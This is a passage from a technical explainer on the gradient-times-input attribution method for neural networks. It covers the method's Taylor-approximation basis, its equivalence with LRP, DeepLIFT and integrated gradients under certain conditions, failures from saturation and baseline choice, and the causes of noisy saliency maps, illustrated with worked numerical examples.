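# Gradient times input: the simplest first-order attribution method

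## What does gradient times input compute, and where did it come from?

Gradient times input is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a temperature reading) by multiplying the feature's value by the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. It is the simplest of a large family of attribution methods. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues described it under that name in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016).

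Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs. A trained network takes a list of numbers, the features x₁ to xₙ, and returns an output f(x), such as a score for the class "boat". A feature's attribution score represents how much it contributed to that output. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it.

Gradient times input starts with the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the slope of the output when only xᵢ changes slightly. Because a network is a chain of simple steps, one backward pass computes all the slopes using the chain rule, much as it does during training.

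Gradients were used as explanations before anyone multiplied them by the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and kept the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Bright spots in the resulting saliency map mark pixels where a small change would move the score a lot. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights.

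In a weighted sum, each pixel contributes its weight times its value, so a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero contributes nothing. Gradient times input therefore multiplies each pixel's gradient, which acts as its weight, by the pixel's value.

### The procedure

For one chosen output f, the score of feature i is

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

with the sign kept. Take a toy network with a single hidden unit, f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), where ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Feed in x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. On the forward run the unit receives 2·2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the output is 9. The backward run multiplies the slopes from the output down: 3 for the last step, 1 for the ReLU (it is on), then 2 and −1 for the two inputs. That makes the gradient (6, −3), and multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 12 and −3.

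These two scores add up exactly to the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) showed in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that this always happens in ReLU networks without biases, the constant terms that most real networks add at each layer.

The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, it is normally the class score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues chose this raw score for a related technique, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Shrikumar and colleagues also used the value before the final nonlinearity. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, does not enforce this choice. It computes attributions for whatever output the user chooses, and its documentation example uses class probabilities.

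When a feature consists of several numbers, their scores are usually added together. A pixel, for example, has three colour channels, and a word enters a language model as an embedding, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers. Montavon and colleagues justify the sum for pixels by arguing that the scores are shares of one total, so shares belonging to the same pixel can be added.

*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) gives a neater argument for words. A model looks up a word's embedding by multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector, a column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient at the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding dimensions. Since the entry is 1, multiplying the derivative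 by it changes nothing, so the sum is also the gradient times input score of the word itself. Captum returns scores in the same shape as the input, so the user has to sum them over the embedding dimensions.

### What the scores estimate

The first-order Taylor expansion replaces a function near a point x by its tangent there:

f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

with every derivative taken at x. Set every feature of z to zero and rearrange:

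f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is the sum of the scores. If only feature i goes to zero and the others stay as they are, a single term survives:

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

So each score estimates how far the output would fall if that one feature went to zero.

Gradient times input drops the expansion's error term, so its estimate may be inaccurate. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) explain that the error vanishes as z approaches x but is not guaranteed to be small further away, and zero can be far from x.

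When a function is curved, gradient times input can misstate how much the output changes when the input is set to zero. Let f(x) = x² and x = 3. The slope at 3 is 6, so the score is 3 · 6 = 18, but the output only falls from 9 to 0. The score is twice the actual change because the tangent at 3 is steeper than the curve between 0 and 3, so following it back to x = 0 gives −9 instead of 0. If the curve flattens out as x grows, the score is too small instead. The extreme case is saturation, where the slope at x is almost zero even though the feature mattered a great deal.

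Setting a feature to zero and running the network again measures the drop directly instead of estimating it. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls this Occlusion-1 and shows that its result equals the feature's value times the average slope between zero and that value. For x², the average slope from 0 to 3 is 3, so the result is 3 · 3 = 9, which is correct. Gradient times input uses the slope at the end point instead of the average, but it is faster. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, it needs a single backward pass, while zeroing each number separately takes 12,288 extra runs.

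### Two different questions

Ancona and colleagues have an investment example that shows why the multiplication is more than a cosmetic change. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

with x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so it ranks the second investment first, by almost ten to one. The products are $105,000 and $10,000, so gradient times input ranks the first investment first, by more than ten to one. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000, a slip; its total of 115,000 is right.)

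Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone deciding where to invest one more dollar needs to know what would change the output, and would get more from the second investment. If the question is where the $115,000 came from, most of it came from the first. Approximation error can't explain the disagreement, because the model is linear. Montavon and colleagues make the same distinction for an image classifier. The gradient addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while a decomposition of the score addresses "what makes this image a car?".

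Researchers use the terms "local" and "global" inconsistently for this distinction. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one, and Captum has adopted their wording. Koenen and Wright use the words nearly the other way round. In a linear model, they call the coefficients global because the same coefficients apply to every input, and the products local because they are specific to one input.

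In a nonlinear system, the two questions can have very different answers. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle two lobes and switch between them chaotically. Near the centre, where the variables x and y are both close to zero, a small change determines which lobe comes next, and the gradient is at its largest. Gradient times input assigns x and y very small scores there because it multiplies the gradient by their near-zero values. Over 500 sampled states, the signed correlation between the gradient-type scores and the group that includes gradient times input ranged from −0.08 to 0.02. This is partly because x and y swing evenly around zero, so multiplying by them flips the sign about half the time. With signs ignored, the correlation still reached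 only 0.35.

### Where it came from

Shrikumar and colleagues named the method in a paper written mainly to introduce DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline run instead of gradients. In the introduction, they describe gradient times input as a simple multiplication that substantially improves saliency maps and is a Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. After that, they mostly use it as a comparison that DeepLIFT is meant to outperform.

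The evidence on images was thin. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network with the VGG16 architecture, a standard image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 pictures in 200 classes. They showed maps of the absolute gradient, gradient times input and DeepLIFT side by side, with colour channels summed and negative scores hidden. The gradient times input maps look better than the gradient maps, but the paper includes no measurement of the difference. Multiplying a map by a photograph also tends to make the map look like the photograph, and Ancona and colleagues later noted that it was unclear how much of the extra sharpness came from this effect.

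In the other test, a second network had to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. The input encoded each position as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so gradient times input keeps only the gradient for the letter present. In the sequence the paper plots, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA.

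The idea of multiplying a value by its gradient predates 2016. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky used it in *Skeletonization* to find which units of a network they could delete. They imagined a gate on every input and hidden unit, open at 1 and shut at 0, and used the derivative of the network's error with respect to the gate to estimate how much shutting it would change the error. By the chain rule, that derivative is the unit's activation times the gradient. This is the same approximation as gradient times input, but applied to the error over a training set instead of to one output.

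Mozer and Smolensky also tested it on input units. In one task, one of four inputs determined the answer. Removing that input increased the error by 5.36, while the estimate was 0.46, too small by a factor of more than ten, but still enough to identify the right input. In another task, removing the inputs with the lowest estimated relevance reduced seven inputs to a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time.

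Researchers also used the dot product for words and sentences before it was called gradient times input. In June 2014, Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, ranked the sentences of film reviews by the dot product of each sentence's embedding with the gradient of a loss. Denil and colleagues extended the derivation to words that December. They regarded this as a saliency map for text and took absolute values, which discarded the sign. A simple classifier given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences classified the sentiment correctly 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% for full reviews and 73.20% for randomly chosen sentences.

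Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) came closest on images, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Alongside layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output score backwards through the layers, they proposed a Taylor decomposition that multiplies a gradient by x − x₀, where x₀ is a nearby point at which the classifier is undecided. They remarked that Simonyan and colleagues had left this factor out without giving a reason. Gradient times input takes the gradient at x, but Bach and colleagues took it at x₀, arguing that the gradient at x need not point towards any nearby undecided point. The 2016 paper therefore seems to have added the plain signed form for a single output, along with the name.

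The method's name varies across software libraries. Captum calls it InputXGradient, describes it as "a baseline approach" and links to the 2016 paper. DEEL's Xplique library for TensorFlow calls it *Gradient ⊙ Input*, where ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and the R package innsight calls it Gradient×Input. In ferret, a library for text models, the class is called GradientExplainer. By default it multiplies the gradient by the input, so a user who expects the gradient alone may not get it.

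### What zero stands for

Every attribution method that explains a difference needs a baseline, an input that stands for "feature absent". Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its baseline, so a feature whose value is zero scores zero whatever its gradient. For example, if black pixels are encoded as zeros, the black pupil of an eye gets no credit, however much the classifier relies on it.

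An input's zero point depends on the preprocessing. If a model predicts electricity demand as 500 − 2T, with T in degrees Celsius, the temperature scores −40 at 20 °C. In kelvin, the same model is 1046.3 − 2K. Its prediction is still 460, but the temperature now scores −586.3. Shifting an input by a constant c adds c times the gradient to its score, even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

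Changing an input's units doesn't change its score as long as the weights change to match. In tenths of a degree, the temperature reads 200, the slope is −0.2 and the score is still −40. The gradient alone changes by a factor of ten, which is one reason to prefer the product. Rescaling the input without changing the network, such as by halving a photograph's brightness, creates a new input with new scores.

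Whether zero is a sensible baseline depends on the case. Koenen and Wright warn that it may not be neutral for the prediction and may lie outside the data. Higgs and colleagues point out that the Lorenz system, in its raw coordinates, never visits the all-zero state. Standardising the inputs, by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its spread, moves the baseline to the average state. Scores then explain departures from the average prediction, and a variable close to its mean gets little credit, which is often reasonable. But the average state may be unrealistic even though it is computed from realistic ones.

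## When does it agree with LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and when does it fail?

LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients often give the same scores as gradient times input, despite looking quite different. All four methods agree exactly if the network uses only ReLUs and has no biases, and the baseline is zero. With biases, gradient times input still matches the basic form of LRP, but it can differ from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The difference matters most when a unit is saturated, because gradient times input may then give a score of zero to inputs that greatly changed the output.

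### Why LRP reduces to gradient times input

In LRP, each unit has a relevance, which goes to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through the weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the total that unit j receives, including its bias.

Take a linear output unit k, a layer of ReLU units j below it, and the inputs i below those.

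1. Start with the output's own value as its relevance: Rₖ = aₖ.
2. Apply the rule once. The output receives zₖ = aₖ, so Rⱼ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · aₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ, and the output's value cancels.
3. Apply the rule again. An active ReLU outputs exactly what it receives, so zⱼ = aⱼ and Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · aⱼwⱼₖ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ. The hidden activations cancel too. An inactive ReLU has no relevance to pass on, so the sum covers only active units.
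4. By the chain rule, that sum of weight products is the derivative of the output with respect to input i. So Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ, which is gradient times input.

Further layers cancel in the same way. Shrikumar and colleagues gave this argument in 2016, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) proved the result by induction over the layers.

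The cancellation depends on the nonlinearities. It holds for ReLU and also for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations, because gradient times input and LRP both assign the pooled unit's entire attribution to that activation. Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A unit that outputs min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is zero while LRP still passes relevance through it.

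The denominators also have to include the biases. Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as an extra input fixed at 1, which receives a share of the relevance. Most versions of the rule add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by something close to zero, and the match is exact only as ε goes to zero. Gradient times input doesn't need ε because it never divides. Relevance also has to start at the output's value, since any other starting value multiplies all the scores by the same factor. The proof doesn't cover LRP variants that use other rules, such as those that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

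### One form for all four methods

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP and DeepLIFT can both run as ordinary backward passes that replace the slope of each nonlinearity f with another number. For DeepLIFT, this applies to the Rescale rule, its basic rule for nonlinearities. Below, z and z₀ are what a unit receives on the actual input and on the baseline.

| Method | Multiplies the gradient by | Slope used at each nonlinearity |
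|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | input | f′(z) |
| LRP (ε near zero) | input | f(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | input minus baseline | (f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀) |
| Integrated gradients | input minus baseline | f′, with the whole gradient averaged along the path |

The table shows why the LRP result holds. For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the true slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

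DeepLIFT's slope equals LRP's when z₀ and f(z₀) are both zero at every unit. This happens with a zero baseline, no biases, and nonlinearities that output zero at zero. Tanh is one such nonlinearity, so DeepLIFT and LRP also agree in a tanh network with no biases and a zero baseline, but neither matches gradient times input there. For DeepLIFT to equal gradient times input in general, the network needs ReLUs and no biases, and the baseline must be zero. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) omits these conditions and describes the Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient times input, citing Ancona and colleagues.

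LRP's slope, f(z)/z, can be far from the true slope when a nonlinearity is not zero at zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful scores with sigmoid units and with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU.

DeepLIFT's slope is the average slope of f between z₀ and z. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. In a deep network, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients can still differ, because a product of average slopes is not generally the average of the products.

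### One network, four sets of scores

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the methods agreeing and then separating:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2)

output = 0.1 + 0.2y

These formulas are reconstructed from the numbers in a small example in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper. The baseline is (0, 0), where y = 2 and the output is 0.5.

| Input | Output | Gradient times input | LRP | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
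|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −0.2) |
| (−1, −1) | 0.1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.133, −0.267) | (−0.133, −0.267) |

At (−0.5, −0.5), the ReLU receives 0.5 and is on. It is also on everywhere between the baseline and this input, so the network is linear there, with a constant gradient of (0.2, 0.4). All four methods multiply that gradient by −0.5. The scores sum to −0.3, the actual change in output from 0.5 to 0.2.

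At (−1, −1), the ReLU's total input is −1, so it is off. Its slope and LRP's ratio of 0 to −1 are both zero, so gradient times input and LRP both give (0, 0). But changing the two inputs lowered the output by 0.4 from its baseline value. DeepLIFT calculates the slope from the changes relative to the baseline. The unit's output fell from 2 to 0 while its total input fell from 2 to −1, so the slope is 2/3. That gives scores of −1 · 0.2 · 2/3 = −0.133 for x₁ and twice as much for x₂. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because the unit stays on for the first two-thirds of the path.

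In this network, the LRP scores also depend on whether the denominators include the biases. At (−0.5, −0.5), leaving both biases out changes the scores from (−0.1, −0.2) to about (0.067, 0.133). The new scores add up to the full output of 0.2, but both signs have flipped. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that LRP's equivalence with gradient times input fails when biases are present. That is true of the rule as they write it, which leaves biases out of the denominators, but not of the rule in the original proofs, which includes them.

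### Saturation

The zeros at (−1, −1) are a case of saturation. A method that uses only the slope there can't detect that a large change turned the unit off.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) rejects gradients as attributions partly because of this failure. It proposes that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output changes, that feature must get a nonzero score. Its counterexample is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

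Zeroing features one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, zeroing either one leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero, so gradient times input gives neither input any credit. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, with a zero baseline, give each input half the credit.

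Sigmoid and tanh units saturate at both ends. Shrikumar and colleagues were particularly concerned about recurrent networks, where these units act as gates that control what the network keeps in memory. Gradient times input may give an input less credit when it opens a gate more firmly, because the slope shrinks as the gate saturates. For example, a sigmoid gate that receives an input of 5 is almost fully open, with an output of 0.993, but its slope is only 0.0066. The input gets a score of 0.033 for the gate's output, although lowering it to zero would reduce the output by 0.493.

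A related problem is that the score can jump at a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, which turns on when x passes 10. As x crosses that point, its score jumps from zero to slightly more than 10 and the bias scores −10, even though the output is still tiny. DeepLIFT's score for x rises smoothly from zero with the output.

### When the scores add up

The scores sum to the output in a ReLU network without biases, as Montavon and colleagues showed, because such a network scales with its input. Doubling the input doubles what every unit receives and doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the output doubles too. The same goes for any positive factor k:

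f(kx) = k · f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k to 1 gives Euler's identity:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

Such a network outputs zero when its input is zero, so the scores are complete with respect to a zero baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) proved in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the scores also equal integrated gradients. The gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so averaging it changes nothing.

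Their proof also covers functions where f(kx) = kᵖ · f(x) for some p of at least 1. For these functions, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by p. For example, f(x) = x² has p = 2, so at x = 3 gradient times input gives 18, while integrated gradients gives the correct 9.

Biases open a gap between the scores and the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed exactly what fills it in a ReLU network:

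f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

The second sum is gradient times input applied to the biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks this identity numerically and reports an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

The gap can be large in practice. Many networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales activations using stored averages, and those averages act as further biases. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones.

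Adding the bias terms makes the scores sum to the output, but it doesn't undo saturation. In the worked network at (−1, −1), the inputs and the bias inside the inactive ReLU all score zero, and the output's own bias gets the entire 0.1. These scores don't show why the output is 0.1 instead of the baseline's 0.5. Srinivas and Fleuret still prefer giving credit to biases, because scores that handle saturation through a baseline depend on which baseline the user picks.

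They also give an example where integrated gradients ranks the inputs oddly. A function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The top-ranked input changes from x₂ to x₁, although the same formula applies at both points. Gradient times input gives (4.5, 1.5) and (12, 4), so x₁ ranks first both times. Both methods' scores sum to the output, 6 at the first point and 16 at the second, so we can't use completeness to decide which ranking is better. Integrated gradients includes the part of the path where x₂ had the larger weight, which is reasonable if the goal is to explain how the output got from zero to its present value.

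### The DNA tests

The network in the 2016 DNA test was good at telling sequences with both GATA and CAGATG from sequences with only one of them. Its auROC was 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, in the one sequence that Shrikumar and colleagues plot, gradient times input missed GATA, which DeepLIFT found.

One plotted sequence can't show how often this happens. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute DeepLIFT's advantage to non-zero biases, but they don't trace the miss to particular units. Saturated ReLUs can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden layers used PReLUs, which have a learned slope for negative inputs where ReLUs output zero.

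Their 2017 test was larger, and its results were more complicated. They generated random 200-letter sequences and inserted up to three copies of binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They trained one network on three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting both together. In each sequence, they found the five best matches to a pattern and compared their attribution scores with how closely they matched it.

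Gradient times input scores jumped at a certain match strength and then barely distinguished good matches from very good ones, so weak matches sometimes got far too much credit. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this to the threshold problem.

Gradient times input occasionally missed TAL1 on the task that required both patterns, but so did integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, even though those two avoid saturation. This may be because all three methods can credit only one of two necessary inputs. For example, if a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, they give all the credit to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues eliminated the misses by using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. This second DeepLIFT rule handles positive and negative contributions separately.

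Saturation may also be rare in some networks. In the same paper, Shrikumar and colleagues tried to turn one handwritten digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, chosen by attribution score. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, and they concluded that saturation and threshold problems are not common on that dataset.

### What the alternatives cost

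Integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradients, according to Sundararajan and colleagues, while gradient times input needs one. Using too few distorts the scores. In the worked network at (−1, −1), five evenly spaced midpoints give scores of (−0.12, −0.24), which sum to −0.36 instead of −0.4. Comparing the sum with the true change in output therefore helps check whether enough gradients were used.

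The extra computation is manageable for a single explanation, but it adds up when attributions are part of training. Hesse and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients made training thirty times slower. They remove the network's biases so that one gradient is enough to compute integrated gradients exactly. They found that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in two application areas.

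DeepLIFT needs much less computation than integrated gradients, with one backward pass plus a forward run on the baseline. But it can fail when a network multiplies activations together, as gated recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) its value is 1, so with a zero baseline the scores should sum to 1. Integrated gradients gives (0.75, 0.25), which does, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives (1, 1), which sums to 2. Gradient times input is even further off, giving (2, 1), which sums to 3.

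The error comes from using the ordinary gradient for the multiplication. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper has a separate rule for products, which gives (0.5, 0.5) here and restores the correct sum. Their 2017 paper still lists recurrent networks as an open question.

DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how someone wrote the network. These two formulas give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

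ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the top formula and (2, −1) for the bottom one. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both formulas, and gradient times input gives (3, −1) for both, because derivatives depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise both LRP and DeepLIFT for depending on the implementation, but this criticism does not apply to the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks if its denominators include the biases, because the rule then equals gradient times input.

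Both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients leave the choice of baseline to the user, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) lists this dependence among DeepLIFT's limitations. In the worked network, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (−2, 0) removes their advantage at (−1, −1). The ReLU outputs zero and the network outputs 0.1 at both the new baseline and the input, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients now give (0, 0), just as gradient times input does.

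Deng and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, both methods neglect black pixels, as gradient times input does. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is close to zero. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results using the average letter frequencies as the baseline, and also by averaging over several baselines made by shuffling the sequence.

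## Why are its scores noisy, and how has it done in tests?

Gradient times input maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high and low scores scattered over neighbouring pixels that look alike. Saturation can make an important feature score too low, but the speckle has other causes. The gradient can change abruptly between almost identical inputs. Networks also respond to features irrelevant to the task, and they give weight to distracting features to cancel them out. In tests, the scores usually beat random ones, but the result depends heavily on how the test removes features.

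### Gradients that jump

A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space. The gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the border, where a unit switches on or off.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, isolated this effect in a network that takes and returns a single number, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They left the weights at their random starting values and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

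They also worked out how fast the similarity disappears. Suppose each input turns on half the units in every layer, and a quarter are on for both of any two inputs. Then half the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients halves with every layer. After L layers it is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers. Residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, lose the correlation much more slowly. With batch normalisation and suitable scaling, a 100-layer residual network keeps a typical correlation of 0.7.

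All of this applies to untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease during training, so their experiment can't show how much noise it causes in a trained model's maps.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) provide some evidence from a trained image classifier in *SmoothGrad*. They blended an image linearly into a copy with noise too faint for a person to notice. The classifier gave the right answer throughout, yet the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly. Because the pixel's own value hardly changes, its gradient times input score must fluctuate too. This example covers only one pixel in one image, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

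### Irrelevant features that get through

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, object that nobody had rigorously verified whether jumps or saturation cause the noise. They propose instead that irrelevant features cause it. A ReLU passes on any positive value, whether or not it helps the classification, so these features reach the output and receive nonzero gradients.

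To test this, they put a 10-by-10 patch of random pixels in the top left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on these images was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps still had high values inside the patch. In a follow-up, they used the same patch in every image and compared several attribution methods. Only DeepLIFT and their own method, RectGrad, assigned little attribution to the patch. Gradient times input was among the methods that assigned it a substantial amount.

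Some of that credit may be correct. A patch that is identical in every image is useless for the task, but it works like a bias, and training doesn't push the network to ignore it. Zeroing the patch could therefore change the output, and gradient times input is meant to estimate that change.

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested gradients on images where they knew which part was informative. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, with the two halves placed at random. The gradients of normally trained networks highlighted both halves. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The gradients of networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to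 fool a model, highlighted only the digit. The noise therefore depends on the model as well as the attribution method.

These tests used the gradient alone. Multiplying it by the input would remove the credit from the black pixels of the meaningless pattern, but not from its bright ones.

### Weights that cancel distractors

Even in a linear model, where the gradient is constant, a feature with a large score may carry no signal. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the interference, x₂ = d, then the model that recovers the signal is f = x₁ − x₂.

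If s = 1 and d = 5, the inputs are 6 and 5, and the scores are 6 and −5. The second sensor's score is five times the size of the output, although that sensor alone contains no information about s. If d = −5, the scores become −4 and 5, so both signs flip while the signal and the output stay the same. The scores correctly describe what the model adds up, and are misleading only if someone takes them to show where the signal is.

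Kindermans and colleagues argue more generally that a model's weights depend on the distractors in the data as well as the signal. If the signal changes the data in direction a, the weights w must satisfy w·a = 1 to recover the signal, and w·b = 0 for every direction b in which distractors change the data. The weights therefore generally don't point along a. For this reason, Kindermans and colleagues note, neuroimaging researchers consider gradients unsuitable for interpreting their models.

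### Why multiplying by the input looks sharper

If the gradient were the same at every pixel, the gradient times input map would be a copy of the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black and white edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with a value of zero also scores zero, whatever its gradient.

A test by Kindermans and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shows how much the crispness depends on those zeros. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, added random noise with a standard deviation from 0 to 0.8, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs. They applied a form of LRP that equals gradient times input in this network.

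Without noise, the gradient-times-input maps were very crisp, partly because the background pixels were exactly zero. They got worse as the noise increased. The plain gradient maps had a noisy background from the start but stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the network kept using the same pixels. Multiplying by the input had hidden the gradient's background noise only while the background was zero.

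The crisp maps also leave out pixels that matter. The gaps at the top and bottom of a handwritten 4 matter because filling them would turn it into a 9 or an 8. The gradient highlighted these gaps, but gradient times input gave almost no credit to pixels outside the strokes. Kindermans and colleagues judged all these maps by eye.

Shah and colleagues cite earlier sanity checks that support the same conclusion. When researchers randomised the model or its training labels, plain gradients changed but gradient times input maps of images stayed much the same, so these maps must depend heavily on the image itself.

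### What averaging over noisy copies repairs

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + noiseₖ)

where M(x) is the map at x. They got the best-looking results with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Fifty copies cost 50 backward passes instead of one. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, again by eye.

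Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input smooths out the jumps, because fluctuations around a value mostly cancel. It can't remove a distractor's weight. In the two-sensor model, the gradient is (1, −1) at every noisy copy, so the average is the same. Irrelevant features that the network responds to consistently also remain. Multiplying the averaged map by the input makes the picture's edges reappear in the map, and zero-valued pixels again score zero.

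### Can one number per feature predict every removal?

Ancona and colleagues wanted a test that didn't rely on how maps look. They defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method has it if, for every set S of n features, the scores add up to the drop in output when all of them go to zero:

Σ (scores in S) = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0)

When n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a zero baseline. When n is 1, each score must equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which Occlusion-1 measures directly.

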